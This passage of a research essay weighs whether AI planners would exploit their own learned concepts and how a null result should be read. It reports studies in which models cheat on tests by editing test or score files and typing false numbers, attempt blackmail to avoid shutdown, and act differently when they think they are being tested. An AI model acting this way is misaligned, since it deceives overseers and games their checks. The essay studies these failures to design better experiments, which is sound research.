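When Sonnet read passages in Spanish, its representation of "Spanish" was active whether it was naming the language, naming a famous author in that language or continuing the text. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French", Sonnet named the language as French and the author as Victor Hugo, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so it must have used some other representation of the language to write. Similarly, if developers find "diamond" by looking for what a model can report,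 retargeting might connect the planner to a representation that the model uses when it talks about diamonds but not when it makes them.

The same study gives an example of a difference that could invalidate the formula for carrying results over. The researchers gave Sonnet a fictional scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, and it never did so in 180 attempts. They then suppressed words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" in its activations. Sonnet then said it was being tested in 3% of attempts, down from 71%, and tried blackmail in 13 of 180. It usually still declined on ethical grounds. A language model's behaviour can evidently depend on whether it believes the situation is real, which is a belief that a maze agent doesn't have.

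### An internal estimate of success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) make the most direct claim to have found an evaluation, in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. They trained a probe to predict, from a model's activations, how likely the model was to solve a problem. The probe still worked when they reduced its input to less than 1% of a layer's activations. They call the units that produce these activations "value neurons". To see whether the model uses them, they set the top 1% to zero in one layer of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the model's accuracy before and after they did this in the second layer.

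| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| Reasoning about science (ARC) | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| Factual recall (PopQA) | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| Factual recall (EntityQuestions) | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Zeroing the same number of random neurons hardly affected performance on mathematics. Xu and colleagues nevertheless call the experiments preliminary. The value neurons may overlap with units whose activations are always large, and removing those units could damage reasoning regardless of what they represent. The estimates are also weak before the model starts to answer. Across four models and two tests, they separated future successes from failures with an average score of 0.67, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.62 for using only the length of the question.

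Even if the neurons represent the chance of success, the experiment doesn't show that the model uses it to compare plans. A student who suddenly lost all sense of how a calculation was going would probably do worse, even if she never compared methods.

The researchers also looked for units, which they called "dopamine neurons", that track changes in the chance of success from one paragraph to the next, and used them to guide a search. At each paragraph, the model wrote four continuations, a probe scored them, and the procedure kept the one with the highest score. Average accuracy on MATH500 across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the procedure chose among the four at random. The search ranks plans by a signal inside the model, but a trained probe outside the model does the ranking. The search is also weak, shifting the model's output distribution by at most 0.64 nats per paragraph,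 so the improvement is little evidence about whether the signal would stay reliable under a stronger search.

Together, these studies find proposals and commitments inside language models, and a signal that may estimate success. They have not yet found a step in which a model compares such estimates and picks the plan with the highest one, but tracing methods miss a lot, so that step may exist.

### Plans in activations and plans in text

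All of these plans are short. A rhyme is a few words away, and the model can choose it in a forward pass, a single run through the network's layers that produces one token. A language-model agent that works for hours instead writes down options, argues for one, calls a tool, reads the result and revises its notes. The proposals, the scores and the choice may be in the text rather than in any one set of activations.

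Some evidence suggests that writing out steps replaces part of a model's internal computation. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the most active word directions throughout much of Sonnet's network, its answers to school mathematics problems suffered much less if it wrote out its steps than if it answered directly. They attribute this to the model writing down what it would otherwise have to hold internally. Researchers who retargeted only a plan held in one forward pass might therefore miss most of the planning in a long task.

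However, the text isn't a full record of the planning. *What's the plan?* cites earlier work in which researchers nudged models toward a wrong answer, and the models often wrote explanations that rationalized it. The answer must have been influencing the models before they wrote the reasons. Similarly, an agent could write a careful comparison of three diamond presses after its activations had already determined which one it would choose.

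Long tasks also involve much more search. Suppose the laboratory agent makes 100 decisions in a project, each time listing ten options and picking the best. By the best-of-n formula, this adds up to as much as 140 nats relative to picking at random. Most of these decisions may be harmless, and the agent can correct some mistakes along the way, but 140 nats is far beyond what a maze experiment could cover. The agent can also combine steps that look innocent separately, such as buying beads, hiring an optician and renting a coating machine, which are all sensible things for a laboratory to do.

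Sokoban is a somewhat better model of a long task than a maze is, but the Sokoban network's plans take a form it learned for that one game. A language model's notes can contain any goal someone can put into words, including a new way for the model to judge its own success.

### Cheating on a test

Language models already exploit scores in long tasks. In June 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, described how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on its tests. Such cases may not be the large-model version of the glass beads, though, so they don't show that the toy experiments are no longer needed.

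But such cheating is closer to fooling the laboratory's inspection camera than to a model exploiting its own concepts, because a test's scorer is outside the model. An agent that passes a programming test by changing the test file may have a perfectly accurate concept of a working program. That concept may even help it cheat, since the agent has to know that its program doesn't work to see a need to change the test.

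Gurnee and colleagues looked inside Claude Opus 4.6 during a case like this. Developers had asked it to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the file that contained the score. The word "realistic" was active in its network as it decided on the edit, and "manipulation" was active as it typed the false numbers. This suggests that Opus represented the numbers as fake, though one transcript can't prove it. If its planner had been maximizing an internal concept of good performance, false numbers should have scored badly by that concept.

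Like the exploited probes, cheating is only indirect evidence about planners. It shows that language models can carry out such plans over many steps, but not whether the plans would also fool the model's own concept.

### Does a sense of correctness survive?

A model that learns to cheat might keep an accurate concept of a correct solution, or that concept might change to include cheating. If it stays accurate, developers could still hope to retarget the planner to it. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems and tracked its judgements as it learned to cheat. The reward was the share of tests it passed, but the tests were incomplete and had three known loopholes. In one, the model returns an object defined as equal to everything, so any comparison with the right answer succeeds.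 They measured true correctness with a complete set of tests that they did not use in training.

The share of programs that passed the flawed tests rose to 86%, while the share that passed the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%. By the end, about 65% of the model's solutions were cheats.

The researchers also asked the model about a fixed set of cheating solutions at different stages of training. At step 40, its reasoning treated 82% of them as correct and identified 11% as wrong. By step 200, it treated 14% as correct and identified 74% as wrong. In one example, the model first treated the always-equal object as a real solution, later expressed doubt that it counted, and finally wrote that it would pass but didn't solve the problem.

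On this evidence, the model's sense of correctness improved. The early figure is more worrying, because developers who retargeted the planner to "correct solution" at step 40 might have given it a concept that counted most cheats as correct. That mistake would resemble the glass beads much more than the cheating itself does. There is no figure from before step 40, so we can't tell whether training caused the mistake or the original model would have made it too.

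The later figures also need a check on honest solutions. Every program in that set was wrong, so a model that had become suspicious of all programs would look as discerning as one that could tell right from wrong. The study's "correctness self-assessment" score can't settle this, because judges rate how clear and well justified the model's opinion is without seeing whether the program works, so a confident mistake can get a high score.

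Beigi and colleagues found a direction in the model's activations that predicts a high self-assessment score quite well. The direction's name suggests correctness, but the labels behind it measure something else. A planner retargeted to that direction might therefore look for programs that the model has clear opinions about, which could include programs that are clearly wrong.

When the researchers removed this direction together with two others, one for predicting what the tests accept and one for describing loopholes, cheating fell by 26 percentage points and ordinary programming skill hardly changed. So the model appears to use some of this knowledge when it cheats. However, failed programs became more common, and the researchers removed all three directions at once, so the result doesn't show what the sense of correctness contributes by itself.

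After the researchers switched the reward to the complete tests, the cheating rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. But when asked, the model could still explain the loopholes about as well as before. When the researchers brought back the flawed tests, frequent cheating returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. So two models can receive the same feedback today and behave differently because of what they learned earlier, which a toy experiment would miss if it started each agent from scratch.

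### Experiments across a range of sizes

Running the same experiment on models of increasing size can help narrow the gap between toy agents and large models. Researchers can reasonably forecast the result for the next size up if it changes smoothly, and a jump at least shows them that the small models were misleading. Beigi and colleagues did this with three Qwen models, keeping the flawed tests and the amount of training the same. The knowledge score is the share of cheating solutions for which the model gave clear answers about correctness, what the tests accept and the loophole.

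| Parameters | Knowledge score | Share of cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.10 | 8% |
| 7 billion | 0.62 | 48% |
| 14 billion | 0.78 | 65% |

Anyone who had tested only the smallest model would have concluded that this reward was fairly safe. That model probably failed to cheat because it couldn't work out how, and its behavior would have been a poor guide even to that of a model five times its size. Gao and colleagues' curves changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, but the simulated robot learned to kneel only with the largest CLIP model.

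The 14-billion-parameter model probably both proposes better plans and has better concepts than the smallest one, so we can't tell from the table which caused the increase. A sweep designed for our question would measure search strength and concept quality separately at each size. It could also pair concepts and planners from models of different sizes, though that would be hard in a language model. Other differences may matter more than size. Among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, a Llama model trained to follow instructions had the highest knowledge score, 0.82, but cheated in only 48% of cases. Beigi and colleagues suggest that its safety training partly suppressed the cheating.

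At least one finding from small language models has carried over to larger ones. In 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues studied tiny models with two layers and found induction heads, which are components that continue repeated patterns. If "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier in a text and the current word is "Mrs", an induction head retrieves the word that followed the earlier "Mrs" and raises the probability of "Dursley". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found the same behaviour in models with up to 13 billion parameters. They could show what the heads do in small models by removing them, but the evidence that induction heads account for most learning from context in the larger models was mainly correlational.

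Induction heads had advantages that planners lack. The small and large models had nearly the same architecture and had all learned to predict text, whereas the maze and Sokoban agents differ from language models in both architecture and training. Researchers could also use the same simple test on a model of any size. They gave the model a random sequence of tokens twice and checked whether any component attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time. This test did not assume that large models resemble small ones, so it avoided the extrapolator's circle. A comparable test for exploitation would need a target that both a tiny model and a frontier model can represent and plan toward, and a ground-truth measure that is equally reliable for both. Working computer programs might be such a target, but "what the user intends" is much less likely to be one, because a tiny model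 may not have the concept at all.

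## What would a negative or a positive result rule out?

Suppose researchers build a small simulation of the materials laboratory and retarget an agent in it to pursue its own concept of a diamond. A plan is a recipe, such as heating carbon and then pressing it, and the simulator records what each object contains. The agent chooses 1,000 recipes in 1,000 different situations, and the researchers' measure counts every product as a real diamond. The concept may be robust, but the result would be the same if the agent's search was too weak to find a flaw in it, or if no recipe in the simulation could expose one. The retargeting may also have failed, leaving the agent to make diamonds out of habit, or the measure may have counted fakes as diamonds.

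### Controls for a null result

Each explanation predicts something different when the researchers change one part of the experiment.

| Explanation | Control | Expected result if the explanation is correct |
|---|---|---|
| The retargeting failed | Retarget the agent to something it doesn't usually pursue | Its choices hardly change |
| The measure misses fakes | Check the same objects with an independent ground-truth measure | The new measure finds fakes |
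| The search was too weak | Let the agent compare more plans | Exploits appear as the search gets stronger |
| The simulation contains no exploitable plan | Run an outside optimizer on a deliberately poor concept | It finds no exploits there either |
| The concept is robust | Run an outside optimizer on the agent's own concept | It finds exploits only in the poor concept |

The maze experiments show why the retargeting needs its own check. The cheese-seeking agent usually reached the cheese without any edit, so an edit meant to retarget it to cheese would have seemed to work in most mazes even if it did nothing. In the simulated laboratory, the researchers could retarget the agent to graphite and check whether it started making graphite. If such edits work in only 60% of runs, only about 600 of the 1,000 diamond runs tested the concept.

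The simulator's record is an excellent measure, but few targets have such a record. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical studies, recommends that when a trial reports no harm from a drug, reviewers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The same questions apply here. If the measure catches only half of all fakes, the 600 useful runs provide about as much evidence as 300 runs with a measure that catches every fake. If it has the same flaw as the concept, it catches none, and more runs won't help. The length of the follow-up matters too, because a coating that wears off after a week would pass an inspection on the first day.

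To test whether the search was too weak, the researchers can let the agent compare 10 recipes per decision, then 100, 1,000 and 10,000. They need to go well beyond the agent's usual search strength, since a concept with heavy-tailed errors can look fine with 10 recipes and fail with 1,000. In a small simulation, they can stop once the agent finds the top-scoring recipe every time, because more search can't change its choice.

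An outside optimizer can look for recipes the agent might have missed. If there are few enough recipes, it can score them all. Otherwise an evolutionary algorithm could search for high-scoring ones. The optimizer must search only recipes the agent could carry out, because adjusting the pixels of the agent's camera image would only find noise that no recipe can produce. If it finds a high-scoring recipe that yields no diamonds, the concept is fragile and the agent either missed that recipe or avoided it.

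If the optimizer finds nothing, the simulation may be too simple to expose a flaw in the agent's concept. For example, if the concept is really "pretty, transparent rock" and diamonds are the only such rocks in the simulation, no search will reveal the mistake. Researchers can check whether the simulation leaves any room for exploitation by testing a deliberately poor concept, perhaps one trained on a handful of examples. But even if the optimizer exploits the poor concept, the better one could still fail on materials that the simulation lacks, such as quartz. The researchers would have to add quartz to the simulation to find out.

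### A flaw the agent ought to find

The researchers can test several parts of the experiment at once by planting a flaw, for example by retraining the concept to score green glass slightly higher than any diamond. If the agent then makes green glass and the measure classifies it as glass, the retargeting worked, the search was strong enough to find this flaw, and the measure can detect at least this kind of fake.

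Drug trials have the same problem. When a new drug does as well as an old one, both may work, or the trial might have given the same result for a useless drug. EFSPI (2024), a European federation of pharmaceutical statisticians, quotes a definition of "assay sensitivity" from a guideline: a trial's ability to tell effective treatments from less effective ones. Researchers can check this by adding a placebo group. If an old drug that works does no better than the placebo, the trial can't show much about the new drug.

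A planted flaw should be about as hard to find as the natural flaws that worry the researchers. Suppose the agent compares 1,000 randomly generated recipes per decision and always picks the one with the highest score. It will almost certainly find a flaw that affects one recipe in 100. It will find a flaw that affects one in 1,000 about 63% of the time, and one that affects one in 10,000 only about 10% of the time. The researchers can plant flaws of different rarity to learn how rare a flaw can be before the agent starts to miss it. A null result is only weak evidence against flaws rarer than that.

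Researchers can also plant only flaws they have thought of. Green glass is easy to describe, but the film on the glass beads would occur only to someone who knew some optics. An agent that finds every planted flaw may still miss natural flaws of a different kind.

### How many clean plans are enough?

The researchers could also look for flaws without using the planner, by drawing recipes at random and checking whether any scores highly without yielding diamonds. If a share p of all recipes are exploits, the chance that n random recipes include at least one is

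1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one recipe in 10,000 is an exploit, the chance that at least one exploit appears is about 1% in 100 recipes, 63% in 10,000 and 99.995% in 100,000. A hundred clean recipes are therefore almost no evidence against a flaw this rare.

We can turn the calculation around to find how common exploits could be if n random recipes contain none. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* derives an upper limit of this kind. For 95% confidence, the limit is the frequency that would give a clean sample only 5% of the time:

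(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons for samples of more than 30. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a certain complication can rule out only a rate above about 5%, with 95% confidence. For 1,000 clean recipes, the limit is 0.3%. If only 300 of the planner's own runs count after allowing for failed retargeting and missed fakes, the limit for those runs is 1%.

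The rule assumes that the trials are independent. A deterministic agent that faces the same situation 1,000 times will choose the same recipe every time, so the 1,000 runs count as one trial. Variations on one situation raise a similar problem. Bush and colleagues made each set of 200 Sokoban levels by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. If they had looked for exploitation in one of these sets and found none, the limit would be 1.5% if all 200 levels were independent. If the agent treats all versions of a design alike, the set would count as only 25 trials, and the limit would be about 11%.

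### Why a directed search breaks the bound

The limit of 0.3% applies to random recipes, but a planner picks the recipe with the highest score. Suppose exploits make up 0.3% of recipes and outscore every recipe for a real diamond. A planner that compares 1,000 random recipes will find and choose an exploit in 95% of its decisions. So if researchers inspect 1,000 random recipes and find no exploits, they still can't rule out a planner that makes fakes nearly all the time.

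The two percentages match because the rule of three gives the frequency at which 1,000 draws would include an exploit 95% of the time, and the planner makes 1,000 draws for every decision. If it still proposes recipes at random, the researchers would need to inspect about 300,000 recipes and find no exploits to conclude, with 95% confidence, that it chooses an exploit in at most 1% of decisions.

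A search can also use information about where to look. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured how much this helps in finding an agent's failures. They trained agents to keep a simulated humanoid standing or to drive a simulated car. They then trained a network to predict which starting conditions were dangerous, using data from earlier versions of the agents, which had failed more often. To find a failure, they repeatedly drew a set of starting conditions, ran the finished agent from the one predicted to be most dangerous, and stopped when it failed.

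For the typical humanoid agent, the guided search needed 33 episodes to find a fall, while random testing needed about 110,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing one fall, random testers would have needed over 300,000 episodes, more than the agent's entire training used. The typical driving agent crashed after five guided episodes, compared with 1,000 random ones. Falls and crashes aren't exploitation, and the testers directed the search here. But if exploits score highly, a planner's search for high scores leads it toward them, whether or not it recognizes them as fakes.

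A guided search can still provide an estimate of how common failures are under random testing, if the researchers correct for the guidance. Uesato and colleagues did this by giving each failure the weight

W(x) = p(x) / q(x)

where p(x) is the probability of starting condition x under random testing and q(x) its probability under the guided search. A failure that the search was ten times as likely to find counts for a tenth as much. To estimate the humanoid's failure rate within a factor of three with 95% confidence, they needed 15,000 guided episodes instead of 510,000 random ones. For a retargeted planner, though, the frequency of exploits among random recipes matters less than how often the planner chooses one.

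Guidance can also lead a search away from failures. Uesato and colleagues reran the agents from situations in which the agents had failed during training. This found no failures in one humanoid agent, although it could still fall. An agent can learn to handle the situations it trained on and still have other weaknesses. A planted flaw that resembles an error the developers have already corrected might give a similarly misleading result.

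### How far should a null result change our beliefs?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robust concept gives a null result with probability 0.95. The remaining 5% are false alarms, in which the measure mistakes a real diamond for a fake. A fragile concept gives a null with probability 0.80 if the search is weak and 0.10 if it is strong. If the researchers initially think the concept is 50% likely to be robust, Bayes' rule gives their belief after a null:

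0.5 × 0.95 / [0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × P(null if fragile)]

The table gives the results, along with those for researchers who start at 10%, as they might with a concept like "what the user intends".

| Belief before the experiment | After a null with weak search | After a null with strong search |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 90% |
| 10% | 12% | 51% |

A null result from the weak search barely changes either belief, because a fragile concept would probably have passed too. Ten such results would raise a 50% belief to 85% if each experiment had an independent chance of finding the flaw. But if the search misses the same rare recipe every time, the belief should stay close to 54%, its level after the first null result.

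The 90% figure assumes that the retargeting worked. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it failed, in which case even a fragile concept would give a null with probability 0.95. A fragile concept would then give a null with overall probability 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.95, or about 0.36, and a null would raise belief in robustness from 50% to only 73%. If a check with graphite reduces the chance of failure to 2%, the same null raises that belief to 89%.

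### Severe testing

According to the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo, in *Severe Testing* (2025), data support a hypothesis only if they agree with it and the hypothesis would probably not have passed the test so well if it were false. A null result from either search agrees with robustness. But if the concept were fragile, the weak search would find exploitation only 20% of the time and the strong search 90% of the time, so only a null from the strong search meets both conditions.

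Severity measures how thoroughly a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. A null result from the strong search leaves one group of researchers 90% confident that the concept isn't fragile and another 51% confident, but both can agree that the test had a 90% chance of exposing a fragile concept. The more doubtful group has no reason to call the experiment weak, because its doubts come from what it believed about the concept beforehand.

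The same data can also test one claim severely and another hardly at all. Suppose 1,000 random recipes contain no exploit. The claim that fewer than 1% of recipes are exploits has then passed a severe test, because at a rate of 1% the sample would almost certainly have included one. The claim that fewer than one in 10,000 are exploits has not, because at that rate the sample would contain none about 90% of the time.

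Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, agree that severity matters but prefer to express it through the Bayes factor, the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. A null result favours robustness by a factor of 1.2 with the weak search and 9.5 with the strong one. Before an experiment, van Dongen and colleagues would ask how far from zero they expect the logarithm of this factor to move, in either direction. With equal starting beliefs, the expected distance is about 0.3 for the weak search and 2.6 for the strong one, so they and Mayo would both choose the strong search.

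They disagree more about how to read the result. Mayo objects that a Bayes factor compares two hypotheses and may leave out the correct one. A single white swan is overwhelming evidence for "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black", but it hardly tests the first claim, because the true share could be 30%. In our example, we got 90% by comparing a robust concept with a fragile one and ignoring the possibility that retargeting had failed. When we included that possibility, Bayes' rule gave 73%. Mayo accepts that the objection applies to tests based on Bayes factors, not to all Bayesian reasoning.

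Mayo is also concerned about selective reporting. Suppose researchers run 20 strong searches on fragile concepts and publish only one that gave a null. Each search has a 10% chance of a null, so the chance of getting at least one is 88%. The published run, taken alone, still has a Bayes factor of 9.5, although the procedure as a whole was a very weak test. A Bayesian who knew about the other 19 runs would count them too, so the practical remedy is to report every run.

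### What would a well-controlled null refute?

If the simulated laboratory passes every check and a strong search still produces only diamonds, that result would be a counterexample to the claim that every retargeted search exploits every learned concept. It would also show that training can produce a concept that at least one planner fails to exploit, which neither of Wentworth's assumptions guarantees.

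A null result would be a weaker test of the claim that a planner will exploit its concept given enough search. If the agent can compare every recipe in the simulation, a null result refutes the claim for those recipes. Otherwise, the planner might start exploiting its concept if it searched more. Suppose one recipe in a million is an exploit that outscores every diamond. An agent that compares 1,000 new recipes in each of 1,000 runs goes through a million recipes in total and has a 37% chance of finding no exploit. But a planner that compares a million recipes for every decision would choose an exploit 63% of the time.

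The clean runs give less reassurance about planners that compare more recipes. By the rule of three, exploits of this kind could make up at most about three recipes in a million after those 1,000 clean runs. A planner that compares ten times as many recipes per decision would therefore exploit its concept in at most 3% of decisions, but the limit rises to 95% for one that compares 1,000 times as many. Both figures assume that the stronger planner draws its recipes from the same source, so neither applies to a planner that can use knowledge of optics to propose the film straight away.

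A null result for "diamond" also leaves open whether more open-ended concepts would fail. The simulation has a fixed list of materials that researchers can check one by one, but nobody can list all the ways a plan might seem to match what the user intends. A plan may satisfy everything the concept covers and still cause harm in some other way, as when the agent's report omits the spilled solvent.

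A null result in a maze would settle even less. Turner expects the problem to be fairly mild when an agent has only a few actions to choose from, even if the agent optimizes a grader's output. People who disagree about planners in general could therefore all have predicted the null result, so it would give them no reason to change their minds.

### What if the agent does make fakes?

If the agent makes coated beads, and goes back to pressing carbon when the researchers lower the beads' score, then a planner can exploit its own concept. One confirmed case refutes the claim that retargeted planners never do this, but it is poor evidence about how often they do. If one of 1,000 independent runs ends in a fake, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.003% to 0.56%.

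A reported exploit still needs confirming. With the invented numbers above, a report lowers the probability that the concept is robust from 50% to 5% if the search was strong, but only to 20% if it was weak. A weak search rarely finds real exploits, so false alarms make up a larger share of its reports. Testing the object again by another method would settle most such cases.

Even a real exploit may be due mainly to a poor concept. If the agent saw only 50 diamonds in training, the experiment may show little more than that 50 examples are too few. Researchers can check by retraining the concept on more varied examples while leaving the planner and its search strength unchanged. If exploitation falls from 60% of runs to 1%, the original result mostly reflects poor training data. If it stays near 60%, the result casts much more doubt on the hope that better concepts will make retargeting safe.

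The edit itself could also make the laboratory agent produce beads. Retargeting may push an agent's activations outside their normal range, where the concept no longer works as it did before. Bush and colleagues' random vectors sometimes moved the Sokoban agent onto the intended route, so an agent can change course for reasons unrelated to the edit's content. If random edits of a similar size make the laboratory agent produce beads as often as retargeting does, the beads aren't evidence that it was maximizing its concept.

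The agent's design further limits what a positive result could show. The simplest experiment would build an agent that picks whichever plan most activates a diamond probe. The probe might have flaws that the concept lacks, and the agent would have the grader-optimizing design that Turner says a planner need not have. Both Turner and his critics would predict that this agent makes fake diamonds. By Mayo's standard, the experiment would not test the claim that planners in general exploit their concepts, because this agent would make fakes even if the claim were false.

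A better experiment would compare two agents with the same flawed concept and the same source of recipes. The first would always choose the highest-scoring recipe. The second would start from its current plan, consider a few changes at a time, and be able to decline a search it expects to end in a fake. If the first agent made fakes in 60% of runs and the second in 5%, this would support Turner's view that the design of the planner matters. If both made fakes in about 60% of runs, it would support the objection that self-knowledge doesn't help with errors an agent can't recognize.

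One of Turner's critics describes how the more careful agent might still go wrong. Suppose it cares about diamonds and finds a cheaper process that leaves some impurities in the stones. It has to decide how much impurity a diamond can contain, and with enough factories even a tiny saving is worth having. Every attempt to cut costs therefore tests the boundary of its concept of a diamond, even though the agent isn't trying to fool itself. The two-agent experiment should include recipes that become cheaper as the stones become less pure, and run long enough for many small savings to add up.
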